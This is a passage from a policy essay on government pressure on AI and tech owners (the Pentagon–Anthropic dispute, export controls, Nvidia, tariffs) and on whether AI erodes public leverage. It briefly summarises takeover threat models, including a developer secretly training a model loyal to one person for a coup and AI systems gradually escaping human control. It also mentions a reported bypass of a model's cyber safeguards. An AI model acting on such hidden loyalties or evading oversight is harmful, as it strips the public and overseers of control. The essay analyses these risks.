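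Four months later the investigation had apparently not begun. On November 28, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a Townhall column by a former Trump official, still urged the president to open it. Meanwhile the administration used other tariffs as leverage. Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights campaigner, quotes an October Politico report that Washington would not lower its tariffs on European steel unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act.

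On November 25 the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods over excess manufacturing capacity. It could raise them to 20% if it considers talks or existing EU commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Although the case does not concern technology fines, the US could readily threaten the higher rate in a dispute about them.

### Whether threats changed EU decisions

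American pressure has almost certainly delayed EU fines. The European Commission was due to announce a fine over Google's advertising business on September 1, 2025. It postponed the announcement after questions from the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, while the EU was waiting for the United States to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%, according to Insurance Journal (2025). MLex reports that a senior US Justice Department official had also suggested a delay. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on September 5.

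The next delay was longer. heise's *Halt of Google fine?* cites reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen stopped another Google fine that officials had planned to announce in March 2026. The European Parliament and 34 organisations demanded that the Commission enforce the law, and the fine came in July. heise described the planned fine as running into billions of euros, so the pressure against it may have reduced the fine as well as delayed it, though nobody has published the original amount.

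Küsters looked for a broader pattern by counting official documents about the Digital Markets Act. The Commission issued 1.34 formal enforcement decisions a month between March 2024 and Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and 0.85 a month from then until May 2026, a fall of 37%. That is only about 14 decisions in each period, though the second was six months longer, so the difference could be due to chance. The first period may also have been busier because it began when the Act's main duties took effect and the Commission opened five investigations at once. Küsters says the pattern is consistent with political pressure but doesn't prove it. His count ends before the Google decisions of July.

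Fines under the Digital Services Act also hint that the threats may have helped American companies. The Commission has fined three companies under the Act: the Chinese retailers AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and Musk's X (€120 million), according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. X, the only American company, got the smallest fine, but the cases concerned different offences. The threats have not stopped new cases. On December 3, 2026, the Commission accused Meta of doing too little about scams on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026).

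Trade threats have worked better against taxes. In June 2025 Canada cancelled its digital services tax, a tax on large technology companies' local revenue, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and a day before the first payments were due. France considered doubling its own tax to 6% but held back, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer took some of the credit, according to The Korea Times (2026). In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned such taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

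António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed an EU-wide digital tax in November. Every member state must agree to it, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*.

Threats have stopped some taxes but only delayed fines. This may be because a government can drop a proposed tax without explaining itself to a court, whereas the Commission has a legal duty to enforce the Digital Markets Act, and a court could annul a decision that it made mainly for trade reasons. Küsters notes, however, that such a motive would be hard to prove. Scott (2026) writes in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* that Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 also made European officials more determined to depend less on the United States. But Europe still runs largely on American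 technology, and Scott doubts that it can afford to replace it soon.

### The race with China

Opponents of AI rules often argue that slowing American developers would give China the lead, and with it military and economic advantages that outweigh whatever the rules protect. The argument holds only if the rules slow American companies, Chinese companies face no similar constraints, and the two governments can't agree on limits for both.

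The argument that regulation slows companies down is much stronger against a long national halt to data-centre construction than against California's law. A halt could hold back every American developer, whereas publishing a safety framework, as California's law requires, takes a few people's time.

China also regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. But China's rules are largely about controlling information. They exempt research and products that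 the public can't use, so they can delay a chatbot's release without slowing the training of the model behind it.

Some owners have also lobbied to sell advanced chips to China. These chips are among the things Chinese developers most lack, so the sales would help them catch up. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. Huang has argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But several hundred thousand advanced chips would probably do more to narrow the gap than a duty to report accidents would.

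Members of both parties now want to write tighter chip controls into the yearly defence bill.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss limits on AI. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements. The talks make a joint limit easier to imagine, but so far they have imposed no requirements on companies in either country.

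## When the executive forces an owner to obey

In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic switch off its two most powerful models. A month later, President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs on Google's behalf. Neither step needed a new law. Governments already choose whom to prosecute, which companies get export permits and military contracts, and which ones to treat as security risks. Officials can use these powers against a single company within days, and a president can also call its board.

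How much the executive can achieve by coercing an owner depends largely on how much each needs the other. A state that can run the business itself, or buy from a rival, can ruin the owner and still get what it needs.

### Yukos

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia. His oil company, Yukos, pumped about a fifth of the country's oil. He and his partners had bought most of the company for a little over $300 million in the 1990s, in privatisation auctions that his bank helped run. He funded opposition parties, and his allies in parliament resisted higher oil taxes. At a televised meeting in February 2003, he complained to President Vladimir Putin about official corruption.

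Police arrested Khodorkovsky's business partner, Platon Lebedev, that July and Khodorkovsky himself on October 25. The tax authorities then demanded back taxes from Yukos that eventually exceeded $27 billion. To collect them, the government auctioned the subsidiary that pumped about 60% of Yukos's oil. In December 2004, an unknown company registered that same month bought it for $9.35 billion. Within days, the state oil company Rosneft, chaired by Putin's aide Igor Sechin, bought that company. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison before Putin pardoned him in December 2013.

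The Russian state sold the main oilfields 17 months after the first arrest, whereas the American government took 21 years to break up Standard Oil. Khodorkovsky lost his freedom of conduct, his profits, his company and his political influence. International arbitrators awarded the main shareholders $50 billion in 2014, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, but Russia has not paid.

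Russia could do without Khodorkovsky because the oil was in Russian ground and the engineers kept working for the new owner. An AI developer would be harder to take over because its researchers could leave, and rivals would soon overtake the models they left behind.

Many Russians resented the men who had grown rich from privatisation, and the treasury collected more oil tax afterwards. But the public had no say over who got the oilfields, which went to a company run by the president's associates.

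### Ant Group

China's campaign against Jack Ma was milder, and the government later relaxed it. Ma controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay and arranged consumer loans. On October 24, 2020, he told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Ant was about to sell roughly $34.5 billion of shares at a valuation of more than $310 billion, which would have been the largest share sale up to that time. Regulators summoned Ma on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

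The regulators also had a legitimate reason to worry about Ant's lending. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks and investors would bear nearly all the losses. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. If this requirement had applied to all of Ant's lending, its share would have risen from about 34 billion yuan to 510 billion. A cautious regulator might have stopped the sale even without the speech, though the timing suggests the speech mattered.

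The campaign soon spread beyond Ant. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. They fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion in 2022. Ma largely disappeared from public view, and in January 2023 he gave up control of Ant, cutting his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%. When Ant bought back some of its shares that summer, it valued itself at about $79 billion, a quarter of the valuation planned in 2020.

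Ma stayed out of prison, however, and remained a multibillionaire, and both companies kept operating. As China's economy slowed in 2022, its leaders began promising support for internet companies, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping seated Ma in the front row at a meeting with entrepreneurs. A week later Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. Xi could humble Ma while growth looked secure, but he needed private investment again when growth became less certain. This is an example of Lindblom's structural power in a dictatorship. The owners got better treatment as a result, but hardly any of them have criticised a regulator in public since.

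### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructs what happened next from emails and sworn statements.

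On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as too dangerous for the military to use and the second treats it as something the military needs. At the same meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors to choose from.

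Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The military got up to six months to switch. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. A day later, the official who had written the case against Anthropic sent Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

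More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Early ruling | Injunction against the government, March 26 | No emergency relief for Anthropic, April 8 |
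| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Supply chain risk | Requires an adversary who might sabotage a system, and the Pentagon had no evidence of one | Depends on what Anthropic can do to the model, whatever its motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | No violation |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The company could not alter or shut down a model once the military installed it, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a high security clearance while the same restrictions were in force. In Washington, the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build its restrictions into future models, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The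 dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The California ruling remains in effect, so other federal agencies may use Claude. But the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government only had to win once to create risks for Anthropic and its customers.

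On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

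Competition weakened Anthropic's position, as OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But the government still wanted Anthropic's next model. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on that model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. A government can keep running a model it has installed without the developer's cooperation, but it needs the developer to provide each improved model.

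Anthropic needed the Pentagon less than Hegseth may have assumed. Its 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, and investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. Anthropic lost business because of the pressure, but the Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted.

### What a president may order

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The 1950 Act lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. It also lets officials demand information from companies. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

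It is doubtful that the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. The Act's regulations let a company refuse an order if the buyer won't accept the company's usual terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the product. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold the military an unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied that the model was the same and only the contract differed. No court has settled the question.

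The Act once allowed the president to requisition property too, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who took over an AI company without authorisation from Congress would therefore face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the steel seizure case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power in 1947. Truman gave the mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

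Courts still use the scale that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Seizing OpenAI by executive order would probably fall at the weak end. But Congress has passed many security laws since 1952, some in very broad terms. If a president relies on one, the dispute is about whether its wording covers AI, and the two Anthropic cases show that judges can disagree about that.

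Courts also offer owners some protection while they wait. Judge Lin suspended the orders against Anthropic 27 days after Trump announced them, whereas no Russian judge did anything comparable for Khodorkovsky.

### Two models held back in June 2026

The administration next used export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods from reaching hostile countries. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos or Fable models, including its own foreign staff in California. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

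Officials had apparently learned of a way around the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It adds that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

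The directive's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had said since 2009 that using software over the internet does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests existing law did not cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The department relaxed the directive on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

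Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an AI company to restrict a model before its release. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI began with about 20 organisations. According to sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Sam Altman by phone not to release the model publicly without approval. Government experts tested the model, with OpenAI specialists in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9.

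The White House said OpenAI was free to choose. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing an executive order of June 2 that rules out compulsory licences for AI models. But the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost both its leading models overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. Altman told employees that a government-limited release was not his preferred arrangement. The request therefore bound OpenAI in practice, even though it had no legal force.

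The delay lasted about two weeks, and a quick check on a model that could help hackers may well have served the public. Outsiders, however, don't know what the check required. A company can appeal against an EU order to withdraw a model, but here the government had made no official decision that OpenAI could appeal against.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

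The one-page accord calls for each company to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and then an independent auditor should check these controls, and a board committee should receive the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

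California and New York both removed outside audits from their AI laws before passing them, so the accord goes further than either law. But a company can be fined for breaking those laws and not for breaking the accord. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards that might later become law, which gave the owners an early chance to write the rules. In exchange, Trump got a public promise of good behaviour a few weeks before the midterm elections.

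### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

In November 2026 President Trump used his influence to try to put an owner back in charge. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12, after reports about his personal conduct and a possible foreign intelligence operation aimed at him. Trump had phoned Huang earlier that week and urged him to stay, according to The New Republic's *Trump Scrambles to Control Nvidia Leadership as Scandal Balloons*. On November 17 Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, according to IBTimes UK's *'Best Thing for the USA'*.

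Nvidia's shares fell by roughly 30%, pulling down the rest of the market. Trump called publicly for Huang's return, and over the weekend of November 21–22 he, the vice president and other officials lobbied the directors. The officials relayed to them Attorney General Todd Blanche's assurances that Huang was not a security problem, according to Hindustan Times' *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*. Blanche's own department was investigating whether two of Nvidia's customers had smuggled chips to China.

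The board reinstated Huang unanimously on November 23. Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO* reports that the board said it was satisfied with his candour and had taken account of what senior officials had told it. The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026) quotes Trump saying more bluntly on television, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do." The directors may also have been moved by the share price, which gave them a strong reason of their own to change their minds.

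Huang held less than 4% of the votes, too few to restore himself to his position, which he now owes partly to President Trump. But Trump needed Huang too, because the AI boom was holding up the stock market and a crash would have hurt the government. Trump's disclosures also show that he had bought between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia shares earlier in the year.

Nvidia's importance had protected it before. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that Trump once considered breaking up the company but dropped the idea after aides told him its lead would be hard to match. The administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July after Huang lobbied Trump in person.

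### Soft nationalisation

Some writers expected this kind of involvement before 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a national project to build superhuman AI. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the government would more likely take control gradually, without taking ownership.

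The argument is that as advanced models gain military value, a government becomes less willing to let private owners decide who can use them and how well to guard them. An outright takeover would be expensive, because the Constitution requires compensation, and it might drive away the researchers. Officials can get much of the same control by vetting staff, approving customers, setting security rules and attaching conditions to contracts. The owners would keep their shares and most of their profits but would have less and less freedom to act.

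Events in June 2026 resembled this prediction. For a few weeks, officials decided who could use two companies' best models, including which of Anthropic's own employees could. Trump has since talked of a federal stake in Nvidia, according to TRT Haber's *Trump'ın Nvidia'dan hisse alımını değerlendirdiği iddia edildi*.

Almost any government intervention can look like an increase in state control, so a better test is whether the controls last. The export directive lasted 18 days and the limits on GPT-5.6 about two weeks. The measure that has lasted longest, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, distances a leading developer from the state. Dependence can also work against the government. If the army, the tax office and the stock market all rely on three or four suppliers, a president may find it too damaging to punish any of them.

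### Obeying a president and answering to the public

When an owner gives way to a president, the president has checked that owner's power, but the public may not have. Hegseth would disagree, since he argued that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide how the armed forces operate, "not unelected tech executives". His argument has force because voters elected Trump, not Amodei, and few people would want a supplier to be able to veto military operations.

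However, one of the restrictions Hegseth wanted to remove protected Americans from surveillance by their own government. Congress had not passed a law on AI-enabled surveillance, so permitting "all lawful uses" would have left much of the decision to the officials doing the surveillance. Forcing Anthropic to agree would have reduced both an owner's power and the public's protection. A security service with an unrestricted model would also need fewer people willing to carry out its orders, which is one reason some researchers worry about AI-assisted coups.

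A public check on owners usually leaves something that citizens can examine and reverse, such as a written rule that applies to every company, a published decision or a vote in the legislature. A phone call to a chief executive leaves none of these. It also lets a president treat companies according to their loyalty, and owners who see this have a reason to make themselves useful to him.

Over time this could merge state and corporate power. Russia went furthest, when Yukos's oilfields passed to a company chaired by the president's aide. In the United States the ties are much looser, and courts and rival politicians still limit them. But when a president protects Nvidia's chief executive and the executive depends on that protection, both have less reason to welcome questions from Congress. Democrats have promised to investigate Huang's reinstatement when they take over the committees in January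 2027. They will be able to demand the records of what the White House told Nvidia's directors that weekend.

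## Whether AI removes the public's leverage

When Democrats demand White House records in January 2027, they will need officials to hand them over and judges to act if the officials refuse. Tax laws and election results also depend on many people to carry them out. Because governments and companies need these people's work, they usually have to listen to them. Several writers argue that advanced AI could end that need, and that the public would then lose its leverage over both governments and AI owners.

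### The argument

Rulers and owners have needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Because people in these roles can refuse to cooperate, rulers have had a reason to offer them wages, schools and votes, or to tax the rich more heavily while conscripting everyone else. If AI and robots could do the work, fight the wars and run the offices, and taxes on AI companies could pay for it all, a refusal would do little harm to rulers and owners. They could then stop making concessions.

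Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on where a state gets its revenue. A state funded by taxes on its people gains when they become more productive, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts. If its revenue came from a few AI companies instead, it would gain more by helping those companies. Even if parents still wanted human teachers, the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools.

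Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on company profits provided 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If other countries came to rely on AI companies for similar shares of their revenue, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold.

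In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. A company that leaves decisions to AI may outcompete one that waits for human managers, and a ministry may work faster if AI drafts its rules. Each change can be sensible by itself. But when people lose influence in one part of society, they become more likely to lose it elsewhere, because companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written media can shape what voters think of those laws. Eventually, even the owners might have little control over companies that AI systems run.

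In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who researches how AI could concentrate power, argues that humans could easily tax AI systems' income at more than 50%. He expects economic power to concentrate among some humans rather than leave human hands altogether. That concentration would still be bad for everyone else.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster way for the public to lose power. Someone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to obey, and they may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed within days. Automated weapons and AI officials that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle. A developer might also secretly train a model to be loyal to one person before an army adopted it, or a small group might keep the best model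 for itself. Because armed forces employ only a small part of the population, people could lose their leverage as soldiers while nearly everyone still had a job.

### What a strike puts at stake

Suppose workers earn 55% of a country's output and 20% of them go on strike. If their pay matches what their work adds, the strike threatens 0.55 × 0.20 = 11% of output. If AI reduces workers' share to 10%, the same strike threatens only 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%, which a government could ignore much more easily.

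But pay is a poor measure of leverage when nothing else can do the strikers' work. In 1974, coal miners were about 1% of Britain's workforce, but coal produced most of its electricity. Their industrial action led the government to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over who governed the country, and lost.

The miners went on strike again in March 1984, stayed out for a year and lost. The government had stockpiled coal by then, power stations could burn more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The electricity supply held up, so the strike put much less pressure on the government.

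A small group of workers could have similar power in an automated economy. If 1,000 technicians maintained the data centres behind a third of a country's output, and nobody could replace them for a month, they could threaten that output while earning almost none of it. The owners would have good reason to pay them well and to look for substitutes. The technicians might use their leverage to raise their own pay without helping anyone else.

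Companies also need customers, and people without wages buy less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses an economic model to explain why this may not prevent layoffs. Suppose there are ten companies, and each can save $1 million by replacing staff. Each company's layoffs reduce spending enough to cost the ten companies a total of $1.5 million in profit, shared equally. A company that lays people off saves $1 million and loses only $150,000 from its own layoffs. If all ten do it, each saves $1 million but loses $1.5 million from the combined drop in spending.

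The paper finds that a voluntary agreement among companies to limit layoffs would not last, because each company would gain by breaking it. Its model is deliberately simple, with identical companies and workers, and doesn't measure what is happening to jobs. But it suggests that owners' need for customers gives the public little leverage unless a government acts on all the companies at once.

### The evidence from oil states

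No state yet gets most of its revenue from AI, so the closest evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of theirs from a resource such as oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. He found at least limited support for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for larger security forces, and it lets an economy grow without the social and cultural changes that usually help to produce democracy.

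Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this conclusion in 2011. A badly governed country may develop little industry apart from oil, so its politics could explain its dependence on oil rather than the other way round. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time and found no evidence that resource wealth held back democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the effect depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries producing at least $100 of oil per person a year did so at less than half the rate of other countries. With a threshold of $500, they did so at about a fifth of the rate.

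They think the difference came from changes in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated the contracts, and oil money began to flow to rulers. Until then, a few international companies had kept most of the profit.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil income harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on any of three measures of democracy and rights. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, a review of the research, concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. His conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that oil destroys democracies, and it is less alarming for the countries where most AI owners live.

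Norway had been a stable democracy for more than 60 years when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Drago and Laine report that its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. They also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Norway only partly answers the AI argument, though, because roughly 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil and its government still needs Norwegians to work. Nobody has yet observed a democracy whose economy could run without most of its citizens' work.

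The comparison with oil also suggests that taxing AI could weaken the public's leverage. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil started to hinder democracy when governments began collecting the profits. A government that took half of AI companies' income could pay every citizen a dividend, but it would also depend less on taxing what those citizens earned. Leaving the money with the owners might be no safer, because the government would then depend on their goodwill.

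Ireland already depends heavily on a few companies for tax revenue. Corporation tax provided more than a quarter of that revenue in 2024, and ten corporate groups paid over half of the corporation tax. When the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple in 2016, the Irish government fought the order in court for eight years. But Ireland still has free elections and has used much of its corporate tax revenue for public services. Its dependence seems to have affected how it treats large companies much more than how it treats its citizens.

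Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last, because AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts much easier to stop.

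### Whether votes depend on being needed

Citizens' right to vote does not depend on how useful they are. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. It treats the loss of human influence as a problem for politics to solve.

Pensioners are good evidence for this view. The state no longer needs most of them as workers or soldiers, yet politicians try hard not to offend them. Since 2011 Britain has generally raised its state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. However, the state still needs workers, and they have reasons to defend pensions because they have retired relatives and expect to retire themselves. That support would disappear if the state no longer needed nearly everyone as workers or soldiers.

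*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls the idea that voters can control AI companies "simply delusional". It cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that American voters were powerless against owners despite universal suffrage, and argues that modern democracies work as intended when they leave economic power alone. This is too sweeping, because elected politicians broke up America's pyramids of electricity companies over the owners' fierce opposition. But those politicians governed a country that badly needed its workers, so their success doesn't show what votes would achieve without that need.

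A legal right can also remain in law after it loses its force. The British monarch may still refuse to approve a bill, but no monarch has done so since 1708. Monarchs fought to keep their power, though, and Parliament established its supremacy only after a civil war and a revolution in the 17th century. Voters might also resist if they saw their power disappearing, but they would have to notice while they still had leverage.

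### Compute as a point of control

AI owners need chips, buildings and electricity even if they don't need many people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, and officials can count the chips inside. A developer can't train a leading model without enough chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A government can block a chip delivery, seize a data centre or cut off its power.

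These powers become more expensive to use as the economy relies more on AI. If 2% of output depends on AI services, shutting them down for a month would cost about 0.17% of a year's output. If half the economy depends on them, the same shutdown would cost more than 4%, and hospitals or power grids might fail. The government could take a smaller step, such as stopping one company's new training runs but leaving its existing models running. The owner could move some computing abroad or build its own power plants.

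However, AI might make it easier for a government to seize a company. If AI did a developer's research, the government would have less reason to fear that the researchers would leave. The owners would then lose some of their protection against seizure, which Russia's oil magnates never had.

As in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, weakening an AI owner doesn't necessarily protect the public. A president who seized the country's data centres could use the models against political opponents, so government control of compute addresses worries about AI owners much better than worries about a coup.

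### Whether competition spreads the gains

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that AI companies may struggle to stay very profitable. Training the world's best model is extremely expensive, but a rival can match it six months later for a fraction of the cost. Some developers then give their models away. User data also matters less than it did, because models now improve largely by practising on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If this continues, competition will keep prices low, and customers will receive most of the benefit.

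Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies have enormous revenues but very thin profit margins and no monopoly power. In that future, the companies reduce inequality of wealth but are still "immensely powerful". Competition could therefore remove much of the owners' profit without reducing their political influence, since a government may depend on a supplier that makes very little profit.

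Their analysis also covers only the market for models. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all the competing developers, still keeps more than half of its revenue as profit.

Competition may also fail to preserve people's bargaining power. In a model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), several AIs compete for the help of humans, who can work with only one of them. An AI without human help produces a fraction θ of what it could produce with it. Competition can then raise the humans' share of the winner's output to as much as

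1 − θ.

If θ is 0.7, humans can get at most 30%, because an AI that offered them more would do better alone. As AI stops needing help, θ approaches 1 and the humans' share approaches zero, however many AIs compete. The model describes AIs that bargain for themselves, but rival companies bidding for human workers would face much the same calculation. Low prices would still help people with other income, such as from shares or a public dividend.

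### How fast work is changing

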